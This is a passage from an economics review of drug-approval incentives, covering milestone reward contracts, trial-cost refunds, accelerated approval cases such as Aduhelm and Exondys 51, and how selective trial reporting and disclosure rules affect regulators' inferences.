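If the company receives its whole reward at the end, the regulator can pay the entry cost multiplied by the final score. Until then, the potential reward rises and falls with the evidence. But a company may need money or market access along the way, and a regulator can't easily take back past sales. The regulator also can't base the reward on the highest score reached, because a null product's highest score has an infinite average.

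The way out is to pay at milestones. A null product's score ever reaches 20 with a probability of at most 1 in 20, so each dollar promised at that level costs at most 5 cents on average. The regulator can therefore treat the entry cost as a budget. If the payments are *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, at evidence levels *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, the contract deters null products as long as

*r*₁/*a*₁ + *r*₂/*a*₂ + … ≤ *C*.

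With an entry cost of $50 million and a single payment at a level of 20, the payment can be at most 20 × $50 million, or $1 billion. The regulator could also spread the same budget over three levels:

| Evidence level | Share of the $50 million budget | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $10 million | $50 million |
| 20 | $20 million | $400 million |
| 100 | $20 million | $2 billion |

A drug that reaches 100 earns $2.45 billion in all. If the whole budget were on the last milestone, it would earn $5 billion there and nothing earlier. The regulator can also pay a little at every level. Under one such schedule, the company's total payment at any point is the entry cost times half the square root of its highest score so far. At a score of 100, that is $250 million, a twentieth of what a company with a final score of 100 would get if it were paid only at the end. Early payments that the company can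 keep use up much of the deterrence budget.

The entry cost is the only cost in the contract. If the company also pays for each patient, it loses even more on null products, but a good drug with a long trial may not earn enough to be worth developing. An earlier multi-stage contract by Bates and colleagues adds the company's spending on each stage to its licence, then scales the total up or down based on that stage's results. However, it fixes the maximum number of stages beforehand.

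### How well can companies play this game?

The contract protects the regulator however the company behaves. A company with a good drug must still decide how much weight each result gets in its score, and a bad choice wastes evidence. To use the best strategy, it must know exactly how its results will vary. Chugg and colleagues simulated simpler strategies and measured how much of the best strategy's value each one captured.

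In one simulation, 70% of patients improve on the drug, compared with at most 50% on an ineffective one, and the company collects payments at evidence levels of 2, 4 and 8. When each additional patient reduced the value of a future payment by 0.5%, every strategy that fixed the weight in advance earned at least 98% of the maximum. When each patient reduced it by 10% and most of the budget was assigned to the last milestone, choosing the weight that makes the evidence grow fastest earned 63% of the maximum. Adjusting the weight for the company's impatience raised that to 87%. A drug trial with several hundred patients over a few years is much closer to the 0.5% case.

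With payment at the end, the adjusted strategy came within 2% of the best in the main simulations, but it did badly when successes were rare. If 2% of patients respond to the drug and 1% would respond to a null one, a single success multiplies the score by about 55, which takes it far past the point where the company planned to stop. The strategy then lost at least 29% of the maximum value. These simulations measure only what the company earns, not how many good drugs would reach patients or how many companies would enter.

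### Which results survive if the company knows more?

| Model | What the company knows about its product | What the regulator must know |
|---|---|---|
| Henry and Ottaviani | The same as the regulator | The prior, research costs and the company's gain from approval |
| McClellan | The same, or a private signal | The same, and how common each signal is |
| Chugg and colleagues | Possibly everything | The entry cost and what counts as a null product |

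Henry and Ottaviani's results hold if the company sees the data first, as long as it can prove what it found and the regulator can see how long the research lasted. They are more vulnerable if the company knows something about the product that the regulator doesn't. In the $50 million example, suppose the company knows its product doesn't work, and the regulator judges only by the prior and the results. If the regulator keeps to its 82% standard, the company stays out, because the trial costs more than its small chance of approval is worth. If approval takes only a 50% belief, the company starts a trial and expects to make about $27 million. Company control would therefore attract useless products, and the table, which gives it a slight advantage, assumes that nobody can recognise them in advance.

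McClellan's falling standard still holds under different assumptions about how the two sides value a product. When companies have private information, the standard still falls for those that report a weak product, and for some that report a strong one it also has the sudden increase. Chugg and colleagues' guarantee doesn't depend on the company's beliefs, patience or attitude to risk. But as with the one-off menu, the regulator must be able to enforce the limit on rewards, and a company that thinks its product has a small chance of working can still expect to profit.

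## Should the regulator share the cost or approve provisionally?

High standards and expensive trials keep out good products as well as null ones. Antibiotics are a clear case because treatments are short, prices are low and doctors hold new drugs in reserve to slow resistance. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* uses published estimates that an average new antibiotic earns about $240 million in present value, and that a trial costs $48.9 million plus $66,000 per patient.

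At those prices, a 300-patient trial costs $68.7 million. A product from the running example, with a 30% chance of working, passes the ordinary 5% trial 27.5% of the time, so the company expects to earn $66 million from it. The company would lose $2.7 million on average, so it doesn't run the trial. If a working antibiotic were worth $2 billion to society and a null one did $2 billion of harm, society would forgo an expected gain of $410 million.

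The regulator could lower its approval threshold or pay part of the trial's cost. In this example, promising to refund 15% of the cost if the drug is approved is enough to change the company's mind, and it costs the public $10.3 million per approved drug.

### Why pay only on approval?

A grant paid before the trial weakens the deterrent against null products, because their owners have less to lose. If the public paid half of the $68.7 million up front, the strictest level needed to keep null antibiotics out would fall from 29% to 14%.

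A refund paid on approval does much less damage, since a null product rarely collects it. With trial cost *C*, prize *R* and refunded share *ε*, the owner of a null product stays out as long as the significance level is at most

*C* / (*R* + *εC*).

For a refund of half the cost, this is 25%. But a refund four years later doesn't help a small company that can't raise $68.7 million today.

### A trial in up to four parts

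*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* combines the refund with a trial that the company can run in stages. Nobody knows what share of patients the drug cures, and the regulator wants that share to exceed a 50% benchmark. The company can run up to four trials of up to 200 patients each. After each one, it can apply for approval with the evidence so far, run another trial or quit.

The regulator measures the evidence with an e-value, a score updated after each patient, as in Chugg and colleagues' contract. Each patient who recovers multiplies the score by 1.46, and each who doesn't multiplies it by 0.54. The regulator approves the drug as soon as the score reaches 20, which caps the chance of a false approval at 5% however many of the four trials the company runs.

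The company plans by dynamic programming, working backwards from the fourth trial. For every possible tally of recoveries and failures up to that point, it calculates the expected profit from each trial size and picks the best, or quits if every size has an expected loss. It then uses these expected profits to do the same for the third trial, and so on back to the first.

In the paper's main case, the company initially considers every cure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, and its best first trial has 79 patients. It needs 52 recoveries for approval and estimates a 35% chance of getting them. The trial costs $54 million, and the chance of immediate approval is worth $84 million, not counting the value of being able to run another trial. If 50 patients recover, a second trial of 100 people has about a 47% chance of winning approval, which makes it well worth its $55.5 million cost. If only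 40 recover, the company quits.

The refund also makes the company's decision to continue depend on how much it has already spent. Past spending normally shouldn't matter, but each dollar spent raises the payment on approval, so a company that has spent more is more willing to go on.

### Why a slightly larger refund can be worse

Suppose a company can either run a single $55 million trial with a 35% chance of approval, or run the same trial and follow it with a second if the first is a near miss. Near misses happen 10% of the time, and the second trial then leads to approval in a fifth of cases. Approval is worth $240 million to the company and $2 billion to society.

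| Refund | Company's plan | Chance of approval | Company's expected profit | Society's expected gain, after refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | One trial | 35% | $29.0 million | $700 million |
| 31% | One trial | 35% | $35.0 million | $694 million |
| 32% | Second trial after a near miss | 37% | $35.2 million | $733 million |
| 60% | Second trial after a near miss | 37% | $41.2 million | $727 million |

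For any fixed plan, the company's profit rises linearly with the refund. The company picks the most profitable plan at each refund level, so its maximum profit is a convex, piecewise linear function of the refund, with a kink wherever the company changes plan.

Society's gain is also made of straight pieces, but they slope down, because the public pays more for the same trials as the refund rises between kinks. At a kink the gain can jump, as it does here at about 32%. The paper proves convexity only for the company's profit, although its abstract describes the social gain as convex too. The best refund is always at the start of a piece, so the paper's algorithm finds the kinks by comparing the company's plans at different refunds, then checks society's gain at each one. The main antibiotic case has 49 pieces.

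### What did the antibiotic simulations find?

The simulated drug cures 65% of patients. With a social benefit of $2 billion per approval, the best refund is 10.8%. This refund raises society's gain by about 5.5% over the same staged trial without a refund and makes the company about 22% less likely to give up.

The paper's headline figures are much larger because they compare the staged trial with a single trial of up to 800 patients. The gain is more than 35%, the figure in the abstract, if the single trial also has its best refund, and 50–60% if it has no refund. Most of the improvement therefore comes from letting the company try again, and little comes from the subsidy.

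The results depend heavily on what the company believes and on the test:

| Change to the main case | Best refund | Gain over a single trial with its best refund |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | more than 35% |
| Trials cost $100 million plus $100,000 per patient | 55% | more than 20% |
| Company expects a 40% cure rate | about 40% | more than 40% |
| Company expects an 80% cure rate | 0% | about 18% or more |
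| Company is confident of 81%, wrongly | 0% | more than 90% |
| A more sensitive test | 2.7% | up to 15% |

The last row is the most important. Under the main test, the score of a drug that cures fewer than 62% of patients tends to shrink, even if the drug beats the 50% benchmark. A drug that cures 60% would probably never win approval, although a conventional 5% test with about 150 patients would pass it 80% of the time. The more sensitive test, which spreads its bets over many possible cure rates, removes most of this problem. With that test, the advantage of the staged trial falls to 15% at most, and it shrinks further as the social benefit grows. So part of the 35% advantage comes from the weakness of the main test.

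The model also requires the regulator to know the company's costs and the value of approval. With the 10.8% refund, a company that overstated its costs by $50 million would collect an extra $5.4 million if it won approval.

### Every approval counts as a success

In the model, society gains $2 billion whenever the regulator approves a drug, whether or not the drug works, so the regulator values every approval, as the companies do.

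This matters little in the main simulation, where the drug works. It also matters little when the company considers all cure rates equally likely, because a drug that just passes after the first trial then has only about a 0.3% chance of being below the benchmark. It matters more if many candidates are no better than existing drugs, because the 5% cap is then the only protection against them, and a refund that keeps more companies going scores well even if the extra approvals are useless. The calculation also counts a drug that cures 51% of patients as much as one that cures 95%.

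The same problem affects the finding that society does better with overconfident companies than with accurate ones. Overconfident companies persist longer, which is good if the drug cures 65% of patients. An overconfident company with a bad drug would also persist, and any approval it won would count as a gain in the model.

### Paying with early sales

Governments rarely pay for late-stage trials. *Conditional and Lenient Drug Approvals* (Xu, Lopomo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US National Institutes of Health spent about 3% of its research budget on clinical testing of drugs that won approval between 2010 and 2019. Direct subsidies to drug companies are also unpopular. But a regulator without a budget can still compensate a company by letting it sell its drug while the final trial is running.

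In Xu and colleagues' model, the company and the regulator have the same beliefs about how well the drug works, but only the company knows what the final trial will cost. The regulator makes one offer:

1. It names the share of patients who may use the drug during the trial, and the efficacy the drug must show to stay on the market.
2. The company accepts if it expects its sales to cover the cost of the trial. Otherwise it drops the drug.
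3. The trial reveals the drug's efficacy, and the regulator either grants final approval or removes the drug.
4. Some years later, competition brings the price down to the production cost.

One offer is enough because every company values sales equally, whatever its trial costs. If the regulator offered several options, every company that ran a trial would choose the one with the highest expected revenue. Xu and colleagues prove this for drugs whose price never falls. For drugs whose price does fall, their single offer achieves at least 97.5% of the best possible result for the regulator in their calibration.

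The regulator can make the offer more generous in two ways. It can widen early access, or it can be lenient, which means promising to accept a final result that it would rather reject. The lenient standard is fixed before the trial, unlike McClellan's falling standard.

### What would the best offer look like?

Xu and colleagues base their numbers on avelumab, a cancer drug sold as Bavencio. It costs $86 per dose, of which $64.50 is profit. They estimate that a fully effective dose is worth $32 more to patients than its price, while a useless one wastes the whole $86. Early access gives the company about $281 million in sales profit during the trial. It also raises later profits from $731 million to $995 million, because doctors and patients get used to the drug. If *a* is the share of patients with early access and *p* the chance of final approval, the company expects to earn, in millions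 of dollars,

281*a* + (731 + 264*a*) × *p*.

Trial costs range from $98 million to $631 million, with every figure in between equally likely. For a drug whose average dose loses society about $15, the choices work out as follows:

| Regulator's tools | Early access | Chance of final approval | Highest trial cost at which the company goes ahead | Share of companies that run the trial | Society's expected gain |
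|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | 60% | $440 million | 64% | $187 million |
| Leniency only | None | about 79% | about $580 million | about 90% | $231 million |
| Early access only | about 43% of patients | 60% | $631 million | 100% | $270 million |

Using both tools also gives $270 million, so leniency adds nothing for this drug. Early access for 43% of patients loses society about $29 million on average during the trial, but it brings in all the companies that would otherwise give up. Giving every patient access would increase that loss without bringing in any more companies.

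The regulator's best offer depends on the drug's prospects. If they are very poor, the regulator shouldn't try to get it tested. If they are slightly better, leniency alone is best, and if they are better still, the regulator should combine leniency with partial access. If the drug is promising enough, the regulator should give everyone early access, because patients gain from it directly, and hold the company to the normal standard at the end.

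Xu and colleagues multiply the $83 million gain by the 79 drugs that received provisional approval in the US between 2015 and 2024, which gives over $6 billion per decade. This total is more an illustration than a measurement, because it assumes that all 79 drugs resemble the one in the table. The gain also depends on some trials costing over $440 million. If none did, every company would go ahead without help and the two tools would add nothing for this drug. The top cost figure, $631 million, comes from a study whose authors had little confidence in it.

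The model leaves out companies that know their drug is useless. With full early access, such a company earns $281 million before the trial ends, so it profits from any trial that costs less, even one that is certain to fail. Limiting early access to 43% of patients cuts this income to $122 million, so partial approval also helps deter these companies. A useless drug must still produce promising early results before it gets early access.

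### Accelerated approval in practice

The FDA's version, called accelerated approval, dates from 1992 and grew out of protests over the wait for HIV drugs. The health department's inspector general explains the procedure in *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2025). A company can show an effect on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, instead of showing that patients live longer or feel better. Neither the law nor the FDA defines "reasonably likely". The company must then run a confirmatory trial, which it can finish while the drug is on sale.

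The FDA's drug centre granted accelerated approval to 307 drugs from 1992 to 2023. Patients get these drugs about three years earlier than they would otherwise, according to Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025), and 15% to 20% of the drugs later leave the market because the confirmatory trial shows no benefit.

Even a sensible policy of provisional approval leads to some withdrawals. Xu and colleagues estimate that for a drug whose average dose is worth exactly its price, the regulator should expect to withdraw approval 23% of the time. The FDA withdrew 22% of the 46 cancer uses it provisionally approved between 2013 and 2017, and they conclude that the agency was close to the best policy and perhaps slightly too cautious. But another 20% of those uses won final approval without statistically significant evidence of benefit,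 and 15% were still in testing after a median of six years. If the missing evidence would be mostly unfavorable, the share of drugs that don't work is well above 22%.

### Makena, Exondys 51 and Aduhelm

The inspector general examined 24 accelerated approvals and found three that raised concerns. The FDA had granted all three despite objections from its own reviewers, its outside advisers or both.

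The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on evidence that it reduced births before 37 weeks, without proof that babies were healthier. A larger confirmatory trial, reported in 2019, found that the drug neither reduced early births nor improved babies' health. The FDA proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the manufacturer contested it, and the drug stayed on sale until 2023. In Xu and colleagues' model, a failed drug leaves the market as soon as the result arrives, whereas Makena's withdrawal took about four years.

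Exondys 51 treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease of boys. The main evidence came from a study of 12 patients, and the FDA's advisers voted against approval in April 2016 (RAPS, 2016). The director of the FDA's drug centre wanted to approve the drug anyway because it raised levels of dystrophin, the muscle protein that these patients lack. Reviewers took their objections to the agency's internal dispute board. According to Pink Sheet's *Sarepta's Eteplirsen Approved After Contentious Internal FDA Debate*, the commissioner declined to overturn the director's decision, and the drug went on sale.

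The manufacturer, Sarepta, then fell behind on its confirmatory trial. When it sought approval for a second Duchenne drug, Vyondys, based on the same surrogate, an FDA official criticised the delay but granted the company's appeal, according to Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs*. Sarepta therefore received provisional approval for a second drug on the same terms it had failed to meet for the first. The Exondys 51 trial was still late when the inspector general reported in January 2025.

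Biogen applied for ordinary approval of its Alzheimer's drug **Aduhelm** after two trials with identical designs gave conflicting results. When that approval looked out of reach, the FDA considered whether the drug qualified for accelerated approval because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. According to the managed-care journal AJMC (2025), the inspector general called this a departure from recommended practice because the original analysis plan didn't include that use of the data. The FDA's files also lacked records of some meetings with Biogen.

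After the FDA approved Aduhelm in 2021, several of its advisers resigned, warning of billions in wasted spending (Lopomo, Ridley and colleagues, 2024, *Optimal Conditional Drug Approval*). Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then agreed to pay only for patients who joined a study of the drug. This resembles the partial access that Xu and colleagues recommend, although the insurer imposed it and the regulator had not planned it. Few patients got the drug, and in 2024 Biogen stopped selling it and abandoned the confirmatory trial. In the model, too, a company drops the trial when early access is too narrow to pay for it.

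Exondys 51 and Aduhelm also show how hard it is to separate planned leniency from improvisation. In the model, the regulator chooses a lower standard before the trial to persuade the company to run it. With Aduhelm, the FDA changed its standard after it had seen the results, when Biogen had already paid for both trials. That kind of leniency can lead other companies to expect the same treatment, but it cannot have persuaded Biogen to run trials that were already over.

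### Trials that come late or never finish

A company with provisional approval would prefer no trial, like Kamenica and Gentzkow's experimenter when the regulator is already willing to approve. If the company expects its drug to fail, each year of delay is worth up to $217 million to it at avelumab's peak sales.

The record up to 2021 is consistent with this. The FDA's drug centre had granted 278 accelerated approvals. Companies had completed confirmatory trials for 139, taking 48 months on average, and 35 drugs had left the market, according to RAPS's *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval pathway*. Of the remaining 104, more than a third had trials past their planned completion dates, according to HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, and four had trials more than five years late. From 2018 to 2021, Medicare and Medicaid,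 the public insurer for people on low incomes, spent over $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials.

Not all delays are deliberate. The inspector general's reasons for them, as reported by Medical Economics, included changes in standard treatment and in a drug's ownership. Patients may also be reluctant to join a trial, where they might get a placebo, when their doctor can prescribe the drug. But manufacturers "face few consequences for delays", according to a study of approvals from 2012 to 2021 quoted by HCPLive.

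In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs. Companies must also report on the trial's progress every six months. Starting the trial first makes the model's bargain more realistic, because the company has to begin spending before it can sell the drug. The company still has an incentive to enrol patients slowly, so the threat of withdrawal remains important.

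The law also created a council within the FDA to keep decisions consistent. The HHS inspector general recommended that the agency specify which applications the council must review. The FDA disagreed and had not adopted the recommendation when the inspector general closed it in May 2026.

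## What changes when the experimenter can choose what to test and what to show?

A welfare minimum, a menu of rewards and a falling approval standard all assume that the regulator knows which trials a company ran, on whom, and with what results. In practice, companies have some freedom to choose which trials they run, whom they enroll and which results they report. A regulator that knows this will trust the results less, and a company that expects this may change what it tests. Patients can end up better or worse off.

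### Three ways to bend a trial

*Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) studies a company that can run its trial where it expects the treatment to work best (selective sampling), give the treatment to patients who would have done well anyway (selective assignment), or run several trials and report the best one (selective reporting).

In their example, a treatment is meant for two cities, Milan and Copenhagen. In each city it works either for everyone or for nobody, with even odds. A patient's health without treatment is 0 or 1, also with even odds, and a treatment that works adds 1. The company treats one patient and reports the patient's health. A 2 proves the treatment works in that city, a 0 proves it doesn't, and a 1 could mean either.

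The regulator estimates the share of the two cities in which the treatment works. It approves the treatment if that share is at least as high as a threshold representing the treatment's burden on patients.

Now suppose the company can find out in advance whether the treatment works in one of the cities. If it does, the company runs the trial there. Otherwise, it runs the trial in the other city. The regulator knows the company does this but can't see which city it checked. A result of 0 now means that the treatment fails in both cities, so the estimate is 0% instead of 25%. A result of 2 means that it works in at least one city, which is true in three of the four equally likely cases. It works in both cities in one of those three cases and in only one city in the other two, so the estimate is 67% instead of 75%.

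The table shows how often each result occurs and what a regulator that expects the manipulation concludes from it.

| Company's conduct | Result of 0 | Result of 1 | Result of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest trial | 4 in 16 trials, estimate 25% | 8 in 16, estimate 50% | 4 in 16, estimate 75% |
| Selective sampling | 2 in 16, estimate 0% | 8 in 16, estimate 50% | 6 in 16, estimate 67% |
| Selective assignment | 2 in 16, estimate 25% | 8 in 16, estimate 38% | 6 in 16, estimate 75% |
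| Selective reporting | 1 in 16, estimate 0% | 8 in 16, estimate 38% | 7 in 16, estimate 71% |

Approval is worth the true share of cities minus the bar. For a thousand treatments, where full success in both cities counts as 1, welfare is:

| Company's conduct | Bar of 30% | Bar of 60% | Bar of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest trial | 213 | 38 | 13 |
| Selective sampling | 238 | 25 | 0 |
| Selective assignment | 206 | 56 | 19 |
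| Selective reporting | 219 | 50 | 6 |

Selective sampling makes bad results stronger evidence against a treatment and good results weaker evidence for it. That helps a lenient regulator, which mainly needs to know which treatments to reject, and hurts a demanding one. At a bar of 70%, no result is good enough for approval, so the company's approvals fall from a quarter of its treatments to none. Both sides lose, and Di Tillio and colleagues call this a credibility crisis. The company would like to promise not to check a city in advance, but if the regulator believed the promise, the company could break it and raise the chance of a result of 2 from 25% to 37.5%.

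Selective assignment has the opposite effect. Most treated patients are now already healthy, so a treatment that works produces a 2 more often. A 2 still proves that the treatment works in that city. A demanding regulator gains because it identifies more of the good treatments. A lenient one loses because a result of 1 is now more likely to come from a healthy patient than from a working treatment. Adding an untreated patient for comparison removes all of that loss in this example. In an honest trial the untreated patient would add nothing, because the regulator already knows how healthy untreated people tend to be.

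These gains depend on the regulator knowing exactly how the company can manipulate the trial. Di Tillio and colleagues also describe their results as illustrative, since each quantity takes only two values and the trial treats one person. A regulator that mistook a manipulated trial for an honest one could easily be misled. Research they cite found that trials that didn't properly hide the next patient's assignment reported effects about 40% larger than trials that did. The usual safeguard is to put each assignment in a sealed envelope that doctors open only after admitting the patient, as in a British trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis published in 1948. Researchers have since read the assignments early by holding the envelopes up to a light.

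### Do people discount manipulated evidence?

Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in a laboratory study also titled *Persuasion Bias in Science*, tested selective sampling on paid volunteers in Montreal. Two bins stood for the two cities. Each held 50 balls, equally likely to be all red or all blue. A "researcher" chose a bin, and both players saw its colour. An "evaluator" then decided whether to implement a project worth one point for every red ball in the two bins. Implementing it meant giving up an income of 10, 40 or 70 points, which served as the regulator's bar. The researcher earned 100 points if the evaluator implemented the project and nothing otherwise.

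For the first 30 rounds, the researcher chose a bin without first seeing a colour. For the next 30, the researcher saw the colour of one bin before choosing. Eighteen pairs played this way. Another 18 evaluators played against a computer that always used the predicted strategy, which was to choose the bin it had seen if that bin was red and the other bin if it was not.

The human researchers followed the same strategy 84% of the time, and a third of them never departed from it. The evaluators were much further from the theory. Two situations separate an evaluator who allows for manipulation from one who doesn't:

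| Situation | Researcher's choice | Should implement | Did, with human researchers | Did, with computer researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 70, red bin | Blind | 100% | 51% | 65% |
| Income of 70, red bin | Informed | 0% | 46% | 46% |
| Income of 10, blue bin | Blind | 100% | 60% | 88% |
| Income of 10, blue bin | Informed | 0% | 43% | 37% |

A red bin implies an expected 75 points if the researcher chose blind and 67 if the researcher had inside information, so an evaluator with an income of 70 should say yes in the first case and no in the second. Evaluators barely reacted to this difference when the researcher was human, and neither change in the table was statistically significant. They reacted more when the researcher was a computer whose strategy they knew, and both changes were significant. This suggests that some evaluators were unsure what strategy the human researcher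 was using.

Researchers escaped the credibility crisis because the evaluators discounted too little. Degan and colleagues calculated each side's average payoff from the choices people made. Inside information raised the researchers' payoff from 59 to 65 points when the evaluator's income was 40, and from 29 to 34 when it was 70, where the theory predicted a loss. The evaluators' payoffs did follow the predicted pattern, rising by two or three points at incomes of 10 and 40 and falling by about a point and a half at 70. At an income of 70, evaluators averaged 68.4 points, less than the 70 they would have earned by refusing every project.

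Everyone in the experiment played the blind rounds first, so part of the difference could come from practice. But Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2024), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, found something similar in a separate experiment on senders who choose which evidence to show. Some receivers partly ignored that the evidence had been selected.

### One good trial out of five

A company can also run whole trials in private and report only one that passes. In the opening section's example, a null product has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five such trials, so 158 null products would have a pass to report, along with almost all of the 300 products that work.

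A regulator that took the pass at face value would think the product had an 87% chance of working. One that knew about the hidden trials would divide 300 by 458 and arrive at 65%. It would still approve, because 65% is above its threshold of 50%, so knowing about the trick doesn't undo the damage. With more hidden trials, a single pass eventually stops persuading anyone:

| Trials each company can run | Null products that get a pass | Chance that a product with a pass works | Welfare |
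|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 87% | 205 |
| 2 | 68 | 81% | 220 |
| 5 | 158 | 65% | 142 |
| 10 | 281 | 52% | 19 |
| 11 | 302 | just under 50% | 0, because the regulator rejects |

The second trial raises welfare. It leads to the approval of 48 working products that failed the first time and 33 more null ones. After that, few working products are left to approve.

The regulator can do much better by asking for two passes. If trials are cheap and everyone knows that each company can run five, 298 working products and 16 null ones will have at least two passes, and welfare is 282. A company that shows only one pass then reveals that it doesn't have a second. Of the thousand products, about two working ones and 143 null ones get exactly one pass in five trials, so a product with only one pass has about a 1% chance of working, and the regulator is right to reject it.

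Either outcome can persist. If the regulator accepts one pass, companies stop testing after one, so a single pass implies a 65% chance that the product works. If the regulator insists on two, companies with working products nearly always produce two, so a single pass implies that the product doesn't work.

The regulator's problem is harder when it doesn't know how many trials a company could have run. Suppose half the companies are small and can afford one trial, and the other half are large and can afford five. If one pass is enough for approval, a product with a pass has a 74% chance of working on average. For a small company's product the chance is 87%, but the regulator can't tell small companies from large ones. If the regulator required at least an 80% chance, it would reject both, and the small company would lose an approval it had earned.

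*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) finds this pattern in a general model of large datasets. Companies with little data and a good product show everything but are still hurt by the regulator's suspicion, while companies with a lot of data and a bad product gain by dropping observations until the rest looks like data from a better product. This deception fails completely if the regulator knows how much data each company has.

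Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014) studied a company that pays for each trial, runs trials one after another in private and chooses which results to show, so only money limits the number of hidden trials. Suppose the company knows its product is null, approval is worth as much as 100 trials cost, and each pass takes 20 trials on average. If the regulator requires one pass, the company makes a large profit, as would the owner of any other null product, so the regulator learns nothing from a single pass. If the regulator requires six passes, the company would expect to pay for 120 trials, so it runs none. A working product needs about seven or eight trials for six passes. The regulator can therefore learn from selected results, but only if it knows roughly what a trial costs compared with the value of approval, the same information that Tetenov's rule required.

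A regulator's suspicion can even force a company to be completely honest. In the model of Dai and colleagues, a company can run secret trials after a public one. If the regulator can't rule out any number of secret trials, there is an equilibrium in which it takes any remaining doubt as a sign that the company has hidden bad news. The company then does best to run a perfect public trial at the start, and welfare is 300. If the regulator is more trusting, the company keeps its 600 approvals, so the outcome depends on how the regulator interprets the absence of further results.

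### Should companies have to report everything?

Governments can leave disclosure to companies, require them to list every trial in a public registry, or require them to publish every result. A registry reveals almost as much as compulsory publication. If the registry lists five trials and the company shows one result, everyone can work out what happened in the other four. *Trials, tricks and transparency* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2009) shows that a compulsory registry combined with a voluntary results database can reveal both the existence and the results of every trial.

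In the five-trial example, the benefit of such a rule depends on what the regulator would do without it. A regulator who sees the whole record approves as soon as the chance that a product works reaches 50%. A pass on the first attempt is enough, and so is a pass after one failure, which puts the chance at 59%.

| Disclosure | Regulator's behaviour | Working products approved | Null products approved | Welfare |
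|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accepts one pass | 300 | 158 | 142 |
| None | Insists on two passes | 298 | 16 | 282 |
| Registry or full reporting | Approves once the record implies 50% | 299 | 73 | 226 |

Requiring full reporting is better than having no rule if the regulator would otherwise be trusting, and worse if it would otherwise be suspicious. When the regulator can see that a company has run only one trial and passed it, the regulator has no reason to ask for another, so a working product goes through 1.3 trials on average instead of 2.5. A regulator that could commit to demanding two passes would do at least as well with the full record as without it, so the drawback of full reporting in this example comes from the regulator's inability to commit.

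### Why forced disclosure can reduce testing

Transparency can also stop companies from running trials at all. For example, a company may already sell a drug that doctors think has a 60% chance of working. A follow-up trial costs $5 million and has an even chance of passing. A pass would add $40 million to the company's sales, and a known failure would cut them by $60 million.

With a compulsory registry, everyone can see that a company that ran no trial isn't hiding any results, so its sales stay the same. The company doesn't run the trial because doing so would lose it $15 million on average.

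Without a registry, doctors who see no result can't tell a company that never ran a trial from one that hid a failure. If they expect companies to run trials, they treat a missing result as a failure, which costs the company $60 million. The company then prefers to run the trial and lose $15 million. Doctors would be wrong to expect anything else, because if they ignored missing results, the company could run the trial, publish a pass or hide a failure, and make $15 million on average.

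Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, finds the same effect in a general model. When nobody can observe how much research a company does, the company does more of it, discloses everything it finds, and is strictly worse off. The extra research can be good for society, in which case a law requiring companies to disclose their results reduces welfare. The argument for such a law is stronger in other cases Henry identifies, where companies withhold evidence.

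Dahm and colleagues likewise find that full transparency deters trials because companies gain less from them. They conclude that a voluntary results database without a compulsory registry is better in principle, but they give registries qualified support when doctors can't correctly predict whether companies run trials. The laboratory results suggest that this exception may be common, since many evaluators failed to allow for selection even in a game with two bins. The deterrent effect may also be weak in practice. Menghan Wang finds that after a reporting requirement was widened, new trials became more common, mainly for existing drugs, apparently because companies learned from each other's results.

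### A company that cares a little about safety

*Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) shows when hidden testing benefits both the company and the regulator. In the model, both want to withdraw a drug that is clearly unsafe, the company perhaps because it fears lawsuits, but the company tolerates more risk than the regulator. Tests are free, and the company can keep running them until a deadline.

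A simplified version has a thousand drugs on the market, of which 600 are safe. The regulator keeps a drug on the market if it has at least a 60% chance of being safe, because an unsafe drug does 1.5 times as much harm as a safe one does good. A further test proves a safe drug safe 80% of the time and an unsafe drug unsafe 50% of the time. Otherwise the test is inconclusive, and the chance that the drug is safe falls to 37.5%. The regulator would then withdraw the drug, but the company would want to keep it on the market.

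| Lowest chance of safety the company accepts | Testing | Safe drugs kept | Unsafe drugs kept | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Public | 600 | 400 | 0 |
| 20% | Hidden | 600 | 200 | 300 |
| 30% | Public | 480 | 0 | 480 |
| 30% | Hidden | 600 | 200 | 300 |

If testing is public, the company that accepts a 20% chance of safety doesn't test. Testing would remove all 400 unsafe drugs but also 120 safe ones, and the company cares more about those. If testing is hidden, the company tests, withdraws the 200 drugs that it can prove unsafe and keeps quiet about the rest. The regulator accepts this silence because 600 of the remaining 800 drugs are safe. Both the company and the regulator are better off than when testing is public.

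The company that accepts no less than 30% would test in public anyway, so secrecy only lets it keep drugs that the regulator would withdraw. In Herresthal's general result, hidden testing likewise benefits both sides when the regulator initially wants to keep the product and the company's standard is far enough below the regulator's. When the two standards are close, openness is better for the regulator. But if the company wanted to keep every drug whatever the evidence, hiding the tests would change nothing.

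The regulator can do best by seeing the company's results only some of the time, such as through random audits. It would fix the probability of seeing them just low enough for the company to keep testing. For the company with the 20% standard, that probability is 71%, and welfare rises from 300 to about 429.

Herresthal applies her argument to studies of drugs that are already on sale. The argument fits these studies better than it fits trials before approval, because a company with an unapproved drug must produce evidence to earn anything from it.

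### A regulator judged in hindsight

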